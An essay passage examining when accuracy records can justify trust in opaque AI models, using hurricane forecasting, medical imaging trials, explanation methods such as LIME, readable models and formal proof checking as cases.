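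The second premise is true almost by definition, since Shen defines this level of access as whatever people need to find out how a model performs on any task and data. In practice, an auditor also needs the data. A hospital that will buy new scanners next year can't test the model on their images today, and it can't check the model's answer for an X-ray unless somebody knows the diagnosis. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort and that looking inside a model can reveal some faults with less data. For example, if people find that a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can expect it to fail on photographs without a spoon before they collect any to test this. The argument therefore shows that people can in principle judge an opaque model by its behaviour, but not that any particular auditor has enough evidence to do so.

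### Which record applies to the next case?

All three arguments assume that people know which cases a record covers. Suppose a model has been right on 95% of 10,000 chest X-rays, and a doctor uses it on a small child's X-ray from a portable machine. The record includes only 40 such X-rays, and the model was right on 28 of them, or 70%. Should the doctor expect it to be right 95% of the time or 70% of the time? Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single output belongs to many classes of case, and a process can be reliable for some and unreliable for others.

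The doctor needs a class that is large enough to measure accuracy but leaves out cases that differ in ways that matter. The narrowest class that fits the case contains only this X-ray, on which the model is either right or wrong. Narrow classes also contain little data, so their accuracy estimates are less precise. The margin of error on the 95% is less than half a percentage point, while the 40 children's X-rays are compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 82%.

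The record alone cannot show which differences between cases matter. The doctor ignores the day of the week but not the patient's age, because children's lungs look different from adults'. Durán acknowledges that some algorithms are only "locally" reliable. One example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Its developers reported success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors, who were not necessarily right. Shen's contract requires somebody to state in advance which cases the model is for, but people still have to choose those cases using what they know about the patients and the disease. So a record can justify trust in a model nobody understands only if somebody understands the task well enough to say which cases are alike.

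### Being right for reasons that will not last

Durán notes that Ptolemy's ancient model of the heavens predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they move. A defender of track records could reply that astronomers were right to trust it for those positions. The planets kept moving in the same way, so the model's mistakes about the causes did little harm to its predictions. For a good record to justify trust, the link between input and answer has to last, and in medicine that link often depends on what people do.

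In a well-known example, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Durán reports that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. London replies that the model was right about who would die under normal care, and would be wrong only if people used it to decide who needed care, a task on which nobody had tested it.

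This reply is correct, but it also shows how a record can stop being valid because people trust it. If a hospital used the model to send asthma patients home, more of them would die, and the predictions would become wrong. Data from before doctors used the model could not reveal this, however many patients they covered. A trial in which doctors act on the model's output could, and London asks for such trials.

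### What people are owed

A good record can justify believing a model's output without making it fair to act on that output. If a bank's model is right about 95% of the people it turns down, the bank has good evidence about its refusals as a group. But a rejected applicant wants to know whether they are in the other 5%, and can't challenge the decision without knowing what it was based on. In the United States, as Shen notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a refusal. This requirement applies even when the lender's model is accurate.

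London argues that testing also protects people from arbitrary power, because it lets them insist that organisations use a model only where tests have shown it works. That protects the public in general but gives the rejected applicant nothing to contest. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons why the judgement is good. The applicant needs a justification, and a list of the model's calculations might not provide one.

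The objection is weaker in medicine, where a patient usually benefits from a correct diagnosis, than in lending, where an applicant may gain nothing from an accurate prediction. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which people were less likely to prefer understandable models to accurate ones in healthcare than in other settings. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to align their verdicts with it unless something outweighs that obligation. But a doctor who did so might be unable to tell a patient why one treatment was better than another, and the patient might need to know that to weigh the side effects and choose a treatment.

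### When a record expires

A record covers one version of a model under the conditions of one period. Durán accepts that justification is always provisional, and that a model stops being reliable if its failures persist. People who depend on a model therefore have to keep checking its predictions against outcomes, which works only if they learn the outcomes quickly. If a company updates a model every six months and takes two years to learn whether a prediction was right, it will have replaced the model four times by the time the first outcomes arrive, and the record will cover a version that nobody is using.

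### How hurricane forecasters came to trust an opaque model

Traditional hurricane models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model instead learns patterns from past weather. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says that forecasters don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong, and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says this makes them a little uncomfortable. The US National Hurricane Center uses the model anyway, mainly because of the model's record.

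Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the NHC scores forecasts. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict the storm's position and strongest winds at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, they measure the distance between each predicted position and the storm's actual one. They also run a simple model that uses only the storm's recent movement and the typical behaviour of past storms. If its average error is e_b and a forecast's is e_f, then

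skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

A forecast that misses by 60 nautical miles when a simple model misses by 200 has a skill of 70%. This comparison helps account for some seasons being easier to forecast than others. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, for example, the simple model's errors were 5–15% smaller than usual for most forecast intervals, so low errors that year were partly due to an easier season.

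| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecasts | 240 | 298 |
| Average official error, 12 hours ahead | 20 nautical miles | 19 nautical miles |
| Average official error, five days ahead | 162 nautical miles | 100 nautical miles |
| When DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones | 12–72 hours ahead, slightly | 48–120 hours ahead |

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the models on the same set of forecasts, so skipping difficult ones could not improve a model's results. At most forecast intervals, DeepMind's model predicted wind strength in the Atlantic about as well as the official forecasts did.

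DeepMind's hurricane model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the season up to September 6. The model's track forecasts beat those of every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and Pacific, and beat the official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. Its wind-strength forecasts were about as good as the official ones, but a method that combines several models did better. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the NHC's Dan Brown names DeepMind's model and that combined method as two of the best aids for forecasting both track and strength.

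The generality problem arises here too. According to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*, the Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026, Isaias, which struck Florida in October. Franklin's figures stop at September 6, so they include no Atlantic hurricanes from that year. KJZZ reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. But DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the NHC's blended forecast did.

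A good record on one task also does not carry over to another. A different AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting storm strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that predicting strength takes very detailed data, and that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a hurricane's development happens.

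WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) describes how the NHC tested AI tools with its partners before using them. The NHC's forecasters still combine several models instead of relying only on the most accurate one. One reason is that average error does not measure how much a forecast shifts between updates. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its early forecasts swung back and forth. Franklin thought the official forecasts had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

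### What made the hurricane record informative

Within five days of a forecast, forecasters learn where the storm went, and this happens for every storm, whatever they predicted. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes its results and scores its own forecasts by the same rules as the models. Its official forecasts are also hard to beat, since their errors one to three days ahead in the Atlantic have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. The hundreds of forecasts each year are less evidence than they seem, because many concern the same storm. In 2025, the 240 Atlantic forecasts covered only 13 named storms. This is a good reason to judge a model over whole seasons, as the NHC's Wallace Hogsett recommends in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

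Physics also helps justify trust in the model, although Franklin told Freedman that the model is not tied to physics and could produce any answer that past data seem to support. Forecasters know what storms can and can't do, and can compare the model's output with physics-based models and aircraft measurements, so they are likely to notice an absurd forecast before anybody acts on it. The laws that govern storms will also be the same next season, even if a warmer climate produces storms unlike those in the training data. However, KJZZ reports that AI weather models can get updates within months or even weeks, so part of the record may soon describe an old version.

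Models for hiring, sentencing and diagnosing rare diseases lack several of these advantages.

| | Hurricane tracks | Hiring | Sentencing | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome is known | Up to five days | Months or years | Years | Often months or years |
| Whose outcomes people see | Every storm | Only those hired | Mainly those released | Mainly those tested further |
| Outside limits on a plausible answer | Physics | Few | Few | Some, from biology |

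Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, hires the 100 that a model recommends, and finds that 80 of them do well. Nobody learns how the other 900 would have done. If all of them would have failed, the model was right about 980 people, or 98%. If all of them would have done well, it was right about only 80, or 8%. More years of the same data would not narrow this range, but also hiring a few of the rejected applicants at random could.

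Courts have trouble checking the accuracy of models that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, because people in prison have little opportunity to do so. Arrest records also miss crimes that the police never discover. A judge can't imprison or release people at random to improve the data. Even if the model had a perfect record, the defendant would still have a claim to reasons for the court's decision.

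With rare diseases, the main problem is that there are too few cases. If a disease affects one in 10,000 patients, a hospital that sees 70,000 patients a year will see about seven with the disease. Collecting the 300 that the rule of three requires to show a miss rate below 1% would take about 43 years. Hospitals could collect them sooner by combining their records, but they use different scanners and see different patients, so somebody would have to decide whether their cases belong in the same class.

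## Do explanations, trials or independent checks add what accuracy lacks?

A hospital that can't collect enough cases to judge a model by its record could instead try to find out what the model's answers depend on. A doctor who knew that they depended on a scanner's mark would have reason to distrust the model, even without data from a second hospital.

### Explaining one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues designed a method called LIME to estimate which parts of a case a prediction depended on. It works on any model that people can run, even an opaque one. To explain a prediction about a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then looks for a simple formula that gives nearly the same outputs by starting from a constant and adding a weight for each visible patch. The best weights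 are those that minimise

sum over copies of π × (f − g)²

where f is the model's output for a copy, g is the formula's output, and π is a number that is larger for copies closer to the original photograph. LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight, so that a person can take in the result. The formula has to match the model only near this one photograph, which is much easier than matching it everywhere.

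Suppose the model from hospital A gives a patient a 90% chance of being ill. Covering the scanner's mark lowers this to 35%, covering the shadow on the lung lowers it to 85%, and covering both lowers it to 30%. A formula with a constant of 30, a weight of 55 for the mark and a weight of 5 for the shadow matches all four outputs. The prediction may well be correct, but it depends almost entirely on the mark.

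Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They had trained their wolf and husky model on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the model, then answered them again after seeing the same ten photographs with explanations.

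| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped most of the students identify the flaw. But every student saw a bad model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one. Hearing the same questions twice may also have made some students suspicious.

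An experiment in which people chose between two models provides better evidence. Both models sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The researchers removed many such words from the training data for the second model, which scored 88.6%. But on web pages about the two subjects, the second model was right 69.0% of the time and the first 57.3%. Mechanical Turk workers who compared explanations from the two models were good at picking the better one, even though it had the lower test score.

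They could do this because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An explanation helps only if the person reading it knows which features should matter. LIME also can't express every reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which can't be explained by selecting patches of the image.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not depend on explanations of black box models for important decisions and should use models simple enough to read. If an explanation matched a model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation is wrong about the model in some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, users can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

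An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, to predict whether people will be arrested again. A formula that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and a defendant might then be told that the model predicts an arrest because he is Black, even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the program's scores, concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, and accused it of racial bias.

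Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions, simple and complex methods often do about equally well. A three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If court staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of their forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A readable model would also let judges see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

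Interpreting a model's results can make it more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more accuracy by interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

This case is strong for tables of meaningful features and weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing. Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images, but thinks developers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. A readable model can also rely on a shortcut. A doctor would immediately reject the rule "if the mark is present, answer 'ill'". But a rule based on past arrests looks reasonable, and reading it does not show how much the arrests reflect where the police chose to patrol.

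### What people do with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readable models help the people who use them. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The researchers chose the formulas and apartments so that the versions almost always gave the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the model's presentation.

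Participants first guessed what the model would predict. The guesses of people who saw the two-feature formula were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups, so they understood the model better. But they did not follow the model's predictions significantly more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. On ordinary apartments, participants would have made smaller errors by adopting the model's price.

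The last apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price, and anyone who could see the formula could in principle work out why. Yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to the wrong price than people who did not. The researchers found the same thing when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

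The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so fewer noticed the odd layout. Their other two experiments are consistent with this. The difference disappeared when participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and also when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Hospitals could try both remedies with doctors. The result is less of a problem for Rudin's argument about finding faults in models, because the participants were members of the public pricing apartments in an online study. An auditor with a week to study the formula would be much more likely to question the weight on bathrooms.

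### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent explanations of their answers, and many also write a reasoning trace, which is long working that comes before the answer. Neither has to describe the calculation that produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such texts help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, and showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

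| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they told the two apart better. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%),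 compared with 40.9% when they saw arguments for and against.

Each acceptance rate also comes from only about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five points, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

Feeling that one understands an answer is a poor sign that the answer is right. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided argument (83.0% of the time, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace), although a different model had written that argument after the answer already existed. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not.

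Practice may not correct this quickly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from a skin cancer model. Each prediction came with a score for how dependable it was and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. People's trust did not steadily come closer to matching the model's performance over the 15 cases. Everyone saw the same kind of map, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maps helped.

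### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal numbers can look for shortcuts there instead of relying on an explanation of its outputs. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that detects collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is the chest tube used to treat them. They made the problem as hard as possible by training on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a tube and half showing neither.

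The model converts each X-ray into 768 numbers and calculates the diagnosis from them. To find out what the numbers represent, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which describes each part of an image using a few of 12,288 possible features. They kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without a collapsed lung. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a misleading clue. Nobody told the agent which images showed tubes. It gave high scores to 38 features, including ones that highlighted tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of images.

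The researchers then compared images in which these features were strong with images in which they were weak. The average difference between their lists of numbers gives a direction, v, along which the model's description of an image changes when the misleading clues change. They trained the final step of the model again to minimise

diagnostic error + λ × (w · v)²

where w is the list of weights that the final step gives to the numbers, and λ determines how strong the penalty is. If w · v is zero, the diagnosis stays the same when the description changes only along v. The model can still detect a tube, but its diagnosis no longer depends on that direction. Versions that penalised several directions at once worked best.

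The test set had 25 patients for each combination of disease and tube, and the researchers reported accuracy for the group on which the model did worst. That accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data, in which tubes did not predict the disease. Several versions trained with the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. With 25 patients in a group, the standard error is about ten points, so small differences mean little. An accuracy of 56% on a yes-or-no question is also barely better than guessing. The method removed much of the harm the shortcut caused, but it did not produce a model that a hospital could use.

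The agent still produced a list of suspicious features from data in which tube and disease always went together, which no test score could do. But the process was not fully automatic, because the researchers used tube labels to choose the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the direction, and to choose settings such as λ.

There are also doubts about how far to trust such methods. In an experiment with photographs of birds, Fel and colleagues penalised a model for relying on the background and let training change the whole network. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the network came to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating the direction during training largely prevented this. In another version, they used an existing method to erase information about the background. A simple detector of the background then had an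 AUC of only 0.59 on the treated layer, but a more flexible one scored above 0.98. A detector's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and blame a feature that the model detects but hardly uses. The text that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied may be such a feature. Some features may also have no name. An AI agent can recognise a tube because people have described tubes, but it may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar texture is a sign of disease or a product of the scanner.

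### Testing the whole process

Even a model that relies only on signs of disease may not help patients, because its benefit depends on what doctors do with its output. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of the model and the doctors' decisions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system first scored the images, then one radiologist read those with a low score and two read those with a high score. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for them. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

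| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The researchers wanted to show that using AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore met its aim, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

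Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the way radiologists read the images. Studies of old images don't include radiologists' responses to the AI. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes an AI system that researchers ran on 249,402 past screenings in Denmark. With its threshold set to match the specificity of the first human readers, it flagged 117 of the cancers that doctors had diagnosed only after a clear screening, compared with 39 for the human readers. Old images can't show whether the difference of 78 would have meant earlier diagnoses, because a radiologist who saw the system's warning could have recalled the woman or dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Radiologists in the Swedish trial actually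 made that decision, which can't be predicted from a test set.

The trial also measured effects on the hospital that a test score for the AI system alone could not have shown. An interim analysis found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the final results show that it did so without increasing false alarms.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. If every extra cancer would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the two numbers should be about equal. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI allowed earlier treatment. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to harm the woman, and some of the difference may be due to chance. The trial also doesn't show that AI saves lives. In The Straits Times' *AI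 screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, explains that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for deaths because deaths take so long to measure.

The trial leaves another clinic with many of the same uncertainties as a test set. It covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A clinic with newer scanners could have the same problem with thresholds that Kelly and colleagues found in London. The trial also tested the scoring and the highlighting together, so it doesn't show what a clinic would gain from either alone. The full results appeared three years after the last woman joined, by which time a company might have replaced its model.

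Britain is therefore running its own trial, called EDITH. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick says the team has already tested four AI systems rigorously for accuracy. The team still plans to spend three years and £10 million on a trial with about 700,000 women at 30 sites. According to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, the trial will randomly assign women to standard screening or to one of two groups with AI. The systems' accuracy qualified them for the trial, but the team does not regard it as enough for routine use. Health services could hardly afford such a trial for every model update.

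### Checking the answer itself

For a few tasks, people can check each answer so thoroughly that it no longer matters where the answer came from. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published two versions of the proof, one in Lean. Lean is a language for writing every definition and step of a proof in exact notation. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

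Mathematicians who want to know whether the conjecture is true don't need to know how often OpenAI's models are right, or to follow the reasoning that led to the proof. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a check accepts every right answer but also a share e of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + e(1 − p))

If a check rejects every wrong answer, every answer it accepts is right, even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Poor accuracy then only means that getting a right answer takes more time and computing power. But if the check passes just 1% of wrong answers, the reliability of accepted answers depends on the model's accuracy. With a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% of accepted answers would be right, compared with more than 99.9% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

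People who rely on a proof in Lean still have to trust the program that checks it. They also have to check that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would pass too. This takes expertise, but the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

Most tasks have no such check because the right answer depends on facts outside the text. A program can verify a proof from the proof alone, but confirming that an X-ray shows cancer takes evidence from the patient's body. Doctors can get that evidence from a biopsy, but they do biopsies mainly when something already looks suspicious, so biopsies expose false alarms more readily than missed cancers. In hiring, people may not even agree on what makes an answer right.

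Software can be checked independently, but only in part. Programmers can test code that a model has written, and for some programs they can prove that the code meets a written specification. But a person has to write that specification, and a program can meet every requirement in it and still delete files that the writer didn't think to mention.
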